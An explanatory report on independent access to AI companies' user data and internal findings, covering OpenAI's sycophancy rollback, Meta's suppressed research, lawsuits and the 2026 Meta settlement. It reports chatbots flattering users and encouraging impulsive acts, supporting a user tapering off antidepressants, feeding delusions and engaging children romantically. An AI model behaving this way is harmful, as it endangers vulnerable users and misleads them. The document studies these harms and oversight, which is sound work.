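# Independent access to what AI companies know about their products' effects on users

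## What AI companies can learn about their users and who else can see it

Companies that run AI chatbots, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini), record what people type and study those records to learn what people use the chatbots for and how the chatbots affect them. Independent access means that people outside the company, such as academics, regulators, courts and journalists, can examine the same records and studies and draw their own conclusions. Outsiders currently see a small part of this material, and the company has usually chosen which part.

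Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, fought with researchers and legislators for years over what its own trials had shown about its users, and much of the argument about AI borrows from that dispute. But people often post on social media in front of others, whereas they talk to a chatbot alone. Nicholas (2024), in *Grounding AI Policy*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology in Washington, gave the example of children eating laundry-detergent pods, which journalists and researchers could see happening online and warn people about. If a chatbot gave equally strange and dangerous advice, the evidence would be in the company's logs. In August 2024 Nicholas could find no major AI company that had publicly shared such logs with outside researchers. The companies have become somewhat more open since then, mostly on terms they set themselves.

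### What the companies hold

Most of the material is usage data, or records of what people do with a product. Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), the company collects whatever a user types or uploads, along with their name, date of birth, payment details, device, approximate location and times of access. The conversations could show that a student started with homework questions in September and was confiding in the chatbot every night by spring. The account and usage records could show that the student is fifteen and that the conversations run past two in the morning. Neither shows the context in which someone uses the product. Nicholas gives the example of a user who asks for an email about an unpaid bill. The request could come from a fraudster, or from someone dreading an awkward exchange with an associate.

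Nobody can read hundreds of millions of conversations, so companies use programs called classifiers to sort them into categories. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reported that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people a week.

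OpenAI warned that the estimate is uncertain, because even an accurate test can measure rare events poorly. Suppose that 1,500 users in a million are really planning suicide, and that a classifier catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It would flag 1,350 people correctly and almost 10,000 by mistake. OpenAI gave no error rates with the estimate, so outsiders cannot work out how far off it might be.

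Product experiments show what people prefer. In an A/B test, a company gives a new version to a small group of users and compares them with users who keep the old one. OpenAI did this in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's default model, and looked at thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Users in the test liked the update, and four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI released it and withdrew it within days because it flattered people, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI conceded in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its A/B tests had lacked the signals to catch this. The tests measured whether people liked and used the chatbot, but were not set up to measure whether it was good for them.

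Surveys can capture what logs leave out, such as whether someone feels lonely or has stopped seeing friends. Internal reports and memos can show what managers knew and what they were trying to achieve. Employees described to Hill and Valentino-DeVries an October 2025 OpenAI memo that set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. An internal finding is any conclusion a company draws about its own product from these sources, whether or not it publishes that conclusion.

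### Testing a model and studying its users

Much of what AI companies publish on safety is model-level research, which studies how the model behaves. User-level research studies what happens to the people who use it. Self-harm is one topic on which the two differ.

OpenAI tested an updated GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, and its automated graders judged 91% of the behaviour to be what the company wanted, compared with 77% for the previous version. This model-level result depends on the company's own definition of a good reply. Clinicians who rated replies on mental health for OpenAI agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) includes a harder model-level question, which is how many times a year the AI encourages suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or fails to discourage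 them, in real conversations where Americans seek support over them. Answering it would require real logs, but would still involve counting replies rather than measuring their effects on users.

To find out whether using a chatbot makes people harm themselves more or less often, a researcher needs a comparison group and needs to know what people did after they closed the app. Test results can differ from what happens to users. A chatbot that answers every mention of suicide with a hotline number might score well on a test, while some of its users call the number and others stop telling anyone about their suicidal thoughts. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues for treating the model as an intervention, as a medical researcher treats a drug, and measuring its effects on people over time. It points out that most safety testing looks at a single moment, while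 some risks build up over months.

Anyone with an account can do some research on how a model behaves, but research on how it affects users is much harder to do from outside the company, and children are the least studied group. Even the companies lack some of the data this research needs, because chat logs don't include users' medical records. The Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group, wants researchers to be able to follow an anonymised user across many sessions and relate the transcripts to health scores or measures of loneliness.

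### The routes to the outside

Michael Wagner, a professor of journalism at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, spent more than 500 hours observing a joint study by Meta and outside academics of the 2020 US election. He called the result "independence by permission". In an interview, *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023), he explained that the academics controlled the design and interpretation but never held the raw data, and that Meta could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds. His criteria for real independence can be reduced here to who chooses the research question, who sees the data, and who can block publication. The answers differ considerably between routes of access.

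| Route | Who picks the question | Who sees the data | Who can block publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company publication | The company | Its staff and any partners it invites | The company |
| Aggregate access | Outside researchers, within the limits of the company's tool | The company holds the conversations; researchers see totals and categories | The company, as far as the contract gives it a right of review |
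| Raw access for vetted researchers | Researchers propose; a public authority approves | The researchers, under security rules | Nobody has a general veto, but access rules can keep out personal details and trade secrets |
| Independent audit | Whoever sets the scope, by law or contract | The auditor | Often the company, unless the law or contract requires publication |
| Data donation | Researchers | Researchers see what users hand over | Nobody at the company; users may withdraw their records |
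| Test accounts | Researchers | Researchers see replies to their own prompts | Nobody directly, though the company can close the accounts |
| Regulators' demands | The regulator | The regulator's staff | The regulator, and confidentiality law |
| Discovery in a lawsuit | Each side's lawyers, supervised by a judge | The parties, their lawyers and experts | A judge, by sealing documents; the parties, by settling early |
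| Leaks | The employee who takes the material | The employee, then journalists or legislators | Editors; the company can threaten legal action |

When companies publish research on their own products, they draw on the fullest data but make every choice about the research themselves. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how this can mislead without any fraud. Staff scientists sign non-disclosure agreements and need approval to publish, so flattering results are published more easily than damaging ones. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), a study of users whose chatbot conversations had fed delusions, calls on companies to commit to publishing safety results whatever the outcome, and to share borderline cases as well as confirmed harm.

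Under aggregate access, a researcher writes a question, an AI model answers it for every conversation in a sample, and the researcher receives only categories and percentages. Anthropic (2026) tried this with three outside groups. It protects users, but no outsider can open a conversation to check whether the model sorted it correctly. Raw access, which gives researchers the individual records, would allow that check. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to give vetted researchers certain data. However, Masiello (2025) noted in *We Need a New Kind of Research for the AI Generation* that the act did not yet cover chatbot providers.

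An audit's usefulness depends on what the auditor is allowed to examine. A policy summary from Stanford recommends that developers give external auditors access to their models, but this would be enough only for questions about the models themselves. Data & Society's *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* goes further, recommending audit trails that record the risks a system detected and how it responded.

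Data donation and test accounts let researchers ask any question, but with much more limited data. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people used their right under European data-protection law to obtain their ChatGPT records and gave them to the researchers. Test accounts require no real users. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) found that safeguards weakened in longer chats, and that two of the chatbot characters it tested eventually supported a test user in tapering off antidepressants. Such tests show what a chatbot can do, but Masiello, whose firm advises AI companies, points out that the prompts reflect what researchers imagine young people type.

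Lawsuits and leaks bring out material that no outsider would have known to request, but they depend on someone having been harmed or an employee being willing to take the risk. Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of talking to ChatGPT. His family found the conversations and sued. According to the Center for Humane Technology, which advised the family's lawyers, the family stated in its filings that ChatGPT mentioned suicide six times as often as he did. Lawyers quote the passages that help their case, so a filing can show what happened to one person but not how common it is.

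### Cause, chance and who takes part

OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed another 981 people for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This correlation fits several explanations equally well. Using the chatbot may make people lonely, lonely people may turn to it more, or an event such as a divorce may increase both loneliness and chatbot use.

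A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning people to conditions at random. With enough participants, the groups start out alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, so a later difference too large for chance must come from the condition. This holds only for what the researchers assigned. In the 981-person trial, they assigned people to text or voice, among other things, but let them decide how long to talk. The trial's finding that voice made no difference was therefore experimental, while its finding about heavy use was only a correlation.

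Trials also have weaknesses. Mitchell and colleagues note that participants drop out, and that people may behave differently when they know someone is logging their conversations. Bak-Coleman and colleagues add, about social media, that a few weeks away from a platform will hardly undo harm that built up over years, so a trial of that design could find no effect even if the platform had caused harm. Trials can also be too small to study rare outcomes. If 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning in a week, a trial of 981 people would include one or two of them. Studying outcomes that rare requires records on millions of users, which the companies have.

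Selection bias is the error that arises when the people or records studied differ from the ones a researcher wants to draw conclusions about. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) started with 553 transcripts donated by users of Replika and Character.AI. Both services offer companion chatbots, which people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. The researchers removed very short transcripts and role-play unconnected with the user's real identity, which left 145. The donors chose what to share, and they may well have held back the conversations that embarrassed them most. A company's own logs don't depend on what users choose to donate, but they cover only that company's customers.

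### Why removing names is not enough

Removing names from chat logs before sharing them may not keep users anonymous. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) cites research from 2000 which found that a postcode, gender and date of birth are together enough to single out about 87% of Americans, and a long conversation can contain much more than that. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 anonymised interviews with professionals. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) used ordinary AI models with web search to link six of 24 scientists' interviews to specific published works. *AgentDoxx* reports 43 verified matches across the whole set, or 3.4%.

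Those interviews were about people's work, which is easy to look up. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) used real chatbot logs. They took earlier conversations with known authors, converted each into a list of numbers that represents its content, and matched anonymous conversations to the nearest known ones. They correctly linked at least one conversation for up to about 10% of users of WildChat, a public collection of chats, and for 50% to 75% of a group of about 30 programmers. These results allowed false matches for up to 10% of people who were not among the known authors. Using software to rewrite the text and disguise its author made almost no difference.

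The method did not identify most WildChat users, and it works only for someone who already has a person's earlier chats, such as a chatbot company. Strangers usually do not have them. Still, anyone who releases logs cannot promise a particular user, perhaps one with a rare illness or an unusual job, that nobody will recognise them.

### Interests in conflict

The public has a practical interest in this information. After tests showed that chatbots gave wrong information about American elections, Google stopped Gemini from answering election questions. Nicholas observes that without figures on how many people had been asking such questions, nobody outside the company could judge whether the change protected voters from false information or mainly made it harder for them to inform themselves.

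But outside access could compromise the privacy of users, who tell chatbots about their health, their sex lives and their employers' business, and who might stop if they expected strangers to read it. Companies also have trade secrets to protect. Nicholas cites researchers at Berkeley who trained an openly available model on 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. They estimated that it reached about 90% of GPT-4's performance for $300. A competitor with a company's full logs could presumably do better.

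Liability also gives companies a reason to keep evidence of harm quiet, or to avoid commissioning a study they suspect would find it. By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. An internal finding that a product harms some of its users is what regulators and parents would most want to read, but plaintiffs' lawyers would want it just as much.

Outsiders can't easily tell which of these motives lies behind a refusal, because privacy is a legitimate reason to refuse but also a convenient excuse. In 2021 Facebook shut down a New York University project in which volunteers used a browser extension to share the political advertisements they saw. The company cited privacy and its settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency. The volunteers had consented, and the Commission replied that the settlement did not forbid the project and that Facebook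 was using it as a pretext.

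## Meta's internal research: leaks, trials and the 2026 settlement

Meta, then named Facebook, began hiring social scientists more than a decade ago to study how its services affected their users. In *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety*, an article for the business channel CNBC, Vanian (2026) describes this as a way for the company to show that it was serious about understanding risks as well as benefits. Some of the early work appeared in academic journals. For a week in January 2012, Facebook reduced the number of cheerful or gloomy posts that 689,003 users saw in their news feeds, then counted the emotional words in what those users wrote. People who saw fewer cheerful posts wrote very slightly more negatively. A Facebook researcher and two academics published the results in 2014, which exposed the company to criticism it would have avoided by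 keeping the experiment secret. Many users were furious that nobody had asked them whether they wanted to take part.

### The documents Frances Haugen took

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents before she left in 2021. She gave them to Congress, the financial regulator and the Wall Street Journal, which began publishing articles about them that September. The slides about Instagram attracted the most attention. On one from 2019, staff wrote that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Another reported that among teenagers with suicidal thoughts, 13% of British users and 6% of American users traced those thoughts to Instagram.

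Facebook replied that readers had misunderstood whom the percentages described. The one-in-three figure covered only girls who had already reported body-image problems. About 1% of all the teenagers in the suicide survey had suicidal thoughts that they felt had started on Instagram. Facebook also said that on 11 of the 12 problems it had asked about, such as loneliness, girls who struggled with the problem more often said Instagram helped than hurt.

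These were fair corrections, though 1% of teenage users would still be a lot of people. Outsiders could argue about the denominators only because Haugen had taken the slides. Facebook then published two of the slide decks with its own notes in the margins and kept most of the rest private.

The surveys also relied on teenagers to judge what had caused their own feelings, a weakness that better denominators would not fix. A girl who feels worse after an evening on Instagram can't know how she would have felt if she hadn't used it. A company can use such answers to decide where to look for harm, but it needs an experiment to measure that harm, and Facebook had already started one.

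### A halted experiment and lawyers in the research process

In 2020 Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen on Project Mercury, a study of the effects of stopping using Facebook and Instagram. The study became public in November 2025 through a court brief by plaintiffs suing Meta, who had obtained its documents in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant material. Reuters reported from the brief that people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta called off further work and did not publish the results. Internally, staff attributed them to negative media coverage of the company, which might have influenced participants' answers. One researcher disagreed and wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another worried that Meta would look like the tobacco companies,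 which had known that cigarettes were harmful and kept quiet. The plaintiffs also allege that Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company had stopped because the method was flawed. He said the people who felt better were those who had already believed that Facebook was bad for them. Expectations are a real problem in this kind of study. A drug trial can give half its participants a placebo, but people who have left Facebook know that they have left, and those who expect to feel better may report feeling better. Researchers can partly address this by asking participants what they expect at the start and comparing people with different expectations. If Meta's data showed the pattern Stone described, publishing the data would have let others check his explanation.

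A much larger version of the experiment did reach the public. It was part of the joint study of the 2020 American election that Michael Wagner observed. Hunt Allcott, an economist at Stanford, and colleagues reported it in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025). They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, and randomly assigned some to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the election and the rest for only the first of those weeks. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations among Facebook users and 0.041 among Instagram users. On a bell curve, 0.06 standard deviations would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

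That is a small effect, although an average can hide larger effects on a few people. The participants were adults, so the result is weak evidence about the teenagers at the centre of the lawsuits. As in Project Mercury, participants' expectations could have influenced their answers. The two studies differed in who could decide to publish. The academics controlled the interpretation in the election study, and their result came out, though it took more than four years. Project Mercury was under Meta's control, and outsiders read about it because plaintiffs had demanded the documents. Reuters quoted findings from the brief that included the direction of the effect but not its size, so a reader could easily imagine a far larger effect than Allcott's team measured.

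By the time the brief became public, other researchers had accused Meta of interfering with their work. In September 2025 two former employees, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a Senate subcommittee that the company had suppressed research on children who used its virtual-reality headsets. According to documents that current and former employees gave Congress, after Haugen's leak Meta's lawyers began screening studies of young people's safety in virtual reality, and sometimes edited or vetoed them. The Washington Post reported that, in an interview with a family in Germany, a teenage boy told the researchers that adults had sexually propositioned his brother, who was under ten, in virtual reality. Sattizahn said his manager then ordered the recording and written notes deleted.

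Meta called this a false narrative stitched together from a few examples, and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual-reality division since the start of 2022, including work on young people's safety. That figure shows that research continued, but not which questions the lawyers removed or which studies nobody proposed.

Involving lawyers also helps a company because a court will not normally make it hand over confidential legal advice. A company that wants to know about a harm without creating evidence might therefore try to run the research through its legal department. But legal advice loses its protection when a client uses it to further a crime or fraud. In October 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court in Washington, DC, ruled that Meta could not keep certain communications confidential. She found that its lawyers had advised researchers to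 block or limit findings on harm to teenagers in order to reduce the company's liability.

Outside researchers were losing access in the same years. In 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool many of them had used to follow public posts.

### The verdicts of March 2026

On 24 March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a case that the state's attorney general had brought over the safety of children on its platforms. The next day a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent in a case brought by a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. The Star's *Meta settles first US case over school costs* (2026) puts her award at a combined $6 million. According to TechDefused's *Meta loses two jury trials over failure to police platform harms*, both cases centred on social science that Meta had paid for, which the plaintiffs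 used to show what the company knew.

Jurors in Los Angeles heard about Project MYST, a survey of about 1,000 teenagers and their parents that Meta carried out with the University of Chicago. It found that parental supervision was only weakly associated with how well teenagers controlled their social media use. Teenagers who had been through stressful events reported more difficulty controlling it. The plaintiff's lawyers also showed a 2018 document in which staff argued that to win over teenagers, the company had to attract children before their teens.

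Meta objected that its opponents had taken findings like these out of context. The objection has some merit for Project MYST, because parents may set limits when a child is already struggling to stop, which could hide a real benefit from the limits. The 2018 document is harder to explain away with context, but it records what some employees wanted and doesn't measure an effect on anyone.

The verdicts were narrower than the headlines suggested. The Los Angeles jurors had to decide only whether the companies had been careless and whether this had harmed one woman. Their verdict therefore doesn't show whether Instagram harms the average teenager, and the six million dollars they awarded is not an estimate of that harm.

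Both companies have appealed the Los Angeles decision, according to Scientific American's *Meta to pay $18 billion and make sweeping app changes* (2026). Meta also said in March that it would appeal in New Mexico. Tech Policy Press, a nonprofit outlet, reported on 6 August that a court there had since ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million for a fund to reduce harm to young people.

Individual awards matter less to Meta than the number of plaintiffs whose claims are still pending. Lawyers use early trials like these, known as bellwethers, to estimate what the remaining claims are worth. In May 2026 Meta settled with Breathitt, a school district with about 1,600 students that had sought compensation for the cost of dealing with students' mental health. The Star notes that DeKalb County in Georgia, with more than 90,000 students, is seeking up to $4.3 billion.

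### Whether liability teaches companies not to look

Four days after the Los Angeles verdict, Vanian published his article on what it meant for AI companies. Meta had paid researchers to study how its products affected people, and their work had become a liability. Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive who testified in both trials, said the findings seemed to contradict the way the company portrayed itself in public. OpenAI and Anthropic have also hired researchers to study how AI affects users and to publish what they find. Vanian argues that these companies must now ask whether it is in their interest to keep funding this work or to suppress it.

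The National CIO Review's *Meta’s Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure* reports researchers' concern that AI companies may concentrate on research on their models and neglect research on users, especially children. A company that did this could keep publishing a lot of safety research, and outsiders would have trouble noticing what was missing.

According to Vanian, Meta began clamping down on its research teams after Haugen became a prominent whistleblower. That was years before any jury awarded damages, so bad publicity and the prospect of investigations seem to have been enough to prompt this. If so, shielding companies from lawsuits would remove only part of their reason for avoiding uncomfortable research.

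One reply to Vanian is that a company can be liable for what it failed to find out. In negligence cases, American courts consider what a reasonably careful company would have known as well as what the company actually knew, and they generally expect manufacturers to test their products and keep up with expert knowledge in their field. An AI company that never checked whether its chatbot made lonely teenagers lonelier could still lose in court if a careful company would have checked.

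But a company can still pay less if it never studied the harm. Juries can add punitive damages when a company knew of a danger and disregarded it, and an internal memo is far better proof of this than an argument about what the company should have known. Plaintiffs also have to show that the harm exists, which may be impossible without the company's data. The benefit of not looking therefore depends heavily on how likely outsiders are to discover the harm themselves. They are less likely to do so with AI companies than they were with Meta, because chatbot conversations are private, so the temptation Vanian describes is probably stronger for AI companies in this respect.

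Another reply is that Meta got into trouble because its public statements did not match its findings. The states that sued it accused it of misleading people about risks it knew of. Publishing the finding and fixing the product would close such a gap and help a company defend itself against accusations of deception. It would help less against claims of negligence, because if the company only partly fixed the harm, future plaintiffs could use the published evidence against it.

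Changes in the law could alter companies' incentives. In the United States, the regulator requires drug companies to test a new medicine's safety in trials before they may sell it. Once it is on the market, they have 15 days to report any reaction that is both serious and unexpected. When every company has to study its products and report what it finds, none of them gains by staying ignorant. Legislators have proposed disclosure requirements for AI companies, but none as demanding as these.

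The alternative is to protect the research from use in lawsuits. Under the federal rules of evidence, plaintiffs can't use a safety repair made after an accident to prove that the company was negligent, since companies might otherwise be afraid to make repairs. Many states similarly keep hospitals' internal reviews of medical errors out of malpractice trials. A comparable rule for research on users would make studies less legally risky to commission, but injured people would lose evidence. Under a broad version, the Los Angeles jurors might never have heard of Project MYST. Protecting only studies that a company promptly publishes or hands to a regulator would avoid rewarding secrecy. A company that expected a bad result could still decline to run the study, so the protection would work best alongside a duty to do the research.

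Nobody can yet say how AI companies have responded to the verdicts. Outsiders can count published studies, but they would not know if a manager had turned down a proposed study in April 2026.

### What the settlement opens to outsiders

Meta's largest case ended before most of its evidence became public. State attorneys general began investigating Instagram's effects on young people in November 2021, soon after Haugen's disclosures, and sued in 2023. The trial opened in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026 and was due to last into October. The two sides settled on 26 August, and Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

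The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) gives the maximum payment as $17 billion over ten years. Meta (2026) gives about $18 billion, as does the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026), because both totals include a separate agreement with Texas. Roughly $5 billion of this depends on whether Meta's competitors accept similar terms. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal, according to Kerr County Lead's *Federal judge approves Meta settlement sending over $1 billion to Texas*.

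Most of the settlement's terms require changes to the apps. Users under 18 get a two-hour daily limit and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either. Two other terms concern access to information, through an auditor and a research foundation.

*What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) sets out the auditor's powers. Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general's offices choose the auditor together, so each side can reject a candidate. The auditor may question Meta's staff, inspect its systems and obtain raw data, internal documents and communications, which is far more access than any outside academic has had. The auditor can also take concerns directly to the states. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding.

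The auditor may see only what is necessary to judge whether Meta is carrying out the settlement. One term, for example, requires Meta to respond within six hours to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content, which an auditor with access to the logs can check precisely. But Meta could pass every audit without teenagers sleeping better or feeling less anxious. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta child-safety leader who testified at the trial, wants the company to be required to achieve results of that kind, and someone independent to measure the harm young people experience. Under the settlement, Meta will itself evaluate how often teenagers have potentially harmful experiences, drawing on research and expert advice.

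The public may never read the audits. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit that studies online platforms, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the reports confidential. Parents would then learn whether the auditor was satisfied, but would not see the figures they would need to judge for themselves. The audits also stop after five years, although Meta says that most of the terms will last ten.

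The research foundation could in principle ask the questions the auditor can't. Meta will give it data from users who consent, for independent research into teenagers' well-being. When Meta announced the foundation, it didn't give a budget or say who would appoint the directors, choose the studies or approve publication. By the tests that Wagner's work suggests, the foundation's independence depends on those details.

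Consent protects users' privacy but introduces selection bias. A boy who is hiding an eating disorder from his parents, for example, has good reason to refuse, particularly if they have to sign the form. If Meta invites millions of users, the foundation could still get a much larger sample than researchers can recruit on their own, with records of what people saw instead of what they remember. If Meta also supplied totals for users who declined, the foundation could estimate how much the volunteers differ from everyone else.

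Neither arrangement would clearly have revealed Project Mercury. The foundation is to receive data about users, not the company's internal findings. The auditor could find such a study, but only while checking compliance, and would report it to officials who apparently could not publish it. In that respect, the public learned more from discovery before the settlement than it is due to learn under the settlement's terms.

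Meta also runs AI chatbots inside its apps, and their effect on children was already in dispute. In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document setting out what the chatbots were allowed to say. The rules let them engage children in romantic or sensual conversation. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. The leak contained no findings about how such conversations affected children.

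The settlement obligations listed by Meta and the California Attorney General apply to Facebook and Instagram, and neither list mentions chatbots. Some of the limits may still affect chatbots, since a teenager who can't open Instagram can't use the one inside it. But Meta has excluded direct messaging from the time limit and the night-time block so that teenagers can keep in touch with friends and family, and Instagram users chat with Meta's AI in the same message threads. If those conversations count as direct messages, teenagers could keep talking to the chatbot after reaching the time limit or at night. The settlement also provides for new competitors, but only those that have at least five million teenage users and work similarly to existing social media apps. ChatGPT probably doesn't meet the second condition.

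Jennifer King, who studies privacy at Stanford, nevertheless told Bansal and Hendrix that the settlement puts AI developers on notice. She thinks they will not get the five to seven years that social media companies had to work out how to treat children.

### Discovery in the chatbot cases

Lawsuits against AI companies are more recent than those against Meta, and much of their best-known evidence came from the families' own devices. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which runs companion chatbots, in October 2024. Her fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide that February after months of conversations with one of the company's chatbots. She also sued Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and declined at that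 stage to rule that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. Discovery could then have shown what the companies knew about young users. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no jury examined their documents.

Adam Raine's family began the case over his death with his ChatGPT conversations. They state in their complaint that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times and that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. If those figures are right, OpenAI could have recognised the danger. The family alleges that nothing in the system stopped the conversations. OpenAI answered that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had got around its safeguards and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. Both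 sides relied mostly on counts of messages in the same transcripts, which cannot establish what would have happened to him without the chatbot.

The family alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing for GPT-4o into one week to release the model ahead of a Google product. Press reports had already described a rushed schedule. OpenAI's test records and emails would show what the testers found and what managers decided to do about it, just as Meta's documents showed why Project Mercury stopped.

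Discovery also lets companies demand information from the people suing them. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had asked the Raines for a list of everyone who attended their son's memorial, along with photographs and eulogies. The family's lawyers called the request harassment. Other grieving parents may decide not to sue if they expect similar requests, and whatever the company knows about their child's case would then stay inside the company.

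Courts can compel AI companies to hand over millions of user conversations. In a copyright case brought by the New York Times and other publishers, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. OpenAI had objected that nearly all of them were irrelevant to the dispute. A random sample of that size would be very valuable for research on users. The publishers' experts could search it for copied journalism, but the court's confidentiality rules did not let them share it with psychologists.

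How much evidence future cases produce depends partly on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that protects online services from most liability for what other people post. A judge who finds that it applies can dismiss a case before discovery begins. The plaintiffs in Los Angeles got past it by suing over features the companies had designed, such as infinite scroll and autoplay, rather than particular posts.

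Chatbot companies have a weaker claim to this protection because it covers information provided by someone else, and a chatbot composes its own replies. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a 2023 Supreme Court hearing that AI-generated text might therefore fall outside the law, and the two legislators who wrote it, Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, have said the same. A company could respond that its model only recombines what other people wrote, or follows the user's instructions. That argument is more plausible when a chatbot summarises a web page than when it gives a teenager advice that appears nowhere else. Character.AI did not use it when it tried to have Garcia's case dismissed, and relied on the First Amendment instead. If judges reject both defences, more families will get far enough to demand the companies' documents, although companies can still settle before a jury sees them.

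## OpenAI's published studies of emotional use of ChatGPT

OpenAI has published some research on its users without a court order. The first large project began after the company gave ChatGPT a new voice in 2024, which sighed, paused for breath and flirted during a live demonstration. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that outside testers began thanking the chatbot and told it they would miss it when the testing ended. OpenAI had not studied users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT before, so a group of its safety researchers worked with the MIT Media Lab, which had experience studying how people interact with computers.

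Researchers at OpenAI and MIT published two linked studies in March 2025. OpenAI's team analysed real conversations and surveyed users, while MIT's team led a randomised trial. Both studies excluded anyone who said they were under 18, according to the joint summary, OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), so neither provides direct evidence about children.

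### Three million conversations

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) studied people who used ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode. They defined power users as those who ranked among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day of the study, and compared them with a random sample of other voice users.

To protect privacy, nobody at OpenAI read the conversations. The researchers wrote instructions for an AI model to act as 25 classifiers. Five broad ones checked for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, self-doubt, compulsive use and dependence on the chatbot. If a broad classifier found something, narrower ones checked for details, such as whether ChatGPT had called the user "honey". This produced about 36 million classifications of just over 3 million conversations. The joint summary's figure of nearly 40 million interactions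 apparently counts the classifications, which makes the sample sound more than ten times larger than it was.

Power users triggered every classifier more often than other users, and triggered some classifiers more than twice as often. But even among the about 6,000 power users who mostly spoke English, most rarely or never triggered a typical classifier. The emotional conversations were concentrated in the top tenth, where a few people triggered some classifiers in more than half of their conversations. This group would be almost invisible in an average across all of ChatGPT's users.

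OpenAI tracked the power users for up to three months. Most hardly changed, while small groups became more emotional or less emotional. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether ChatGPT had caused these changes, because they knew too little about what else was happening in the users' lives.

The survey drew 4,076 replies, 1,743 of them from power users. Power users were only slightly more likely than other respondents to consider ChatGPT a friend, and most people in both groups did not. Those who did triggered the classifiers more often, which suggests that the classifiers were detecting something real, though this check covered only about 400 people. The survey appeared as a pop-up on ChatGPT's website, but Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones, so many of the people OpenAI most wanted to hear from may never have seen the survey.

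OpenAI published the instructions for its classifiers, so outsiders can run the classifiers on other conversations, such as the public WildChat collection, but not on the conversations in the study. OpenAI had tested each classifier on only a small set of internal examples.

### What the trial randomised

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial. The researchers recruited 2,539 American adults and paid $100 to each of the 981 who completed it. They randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of ChatGPT: text, a professional and rather distant voice, or a warmer and more expressive one. They also assigned each person one of three tasks. Some received a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for. Others received an impersonal one, such as how historical events had shaped technology,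 and the rest could talk about anything. Everyone was supposed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days.

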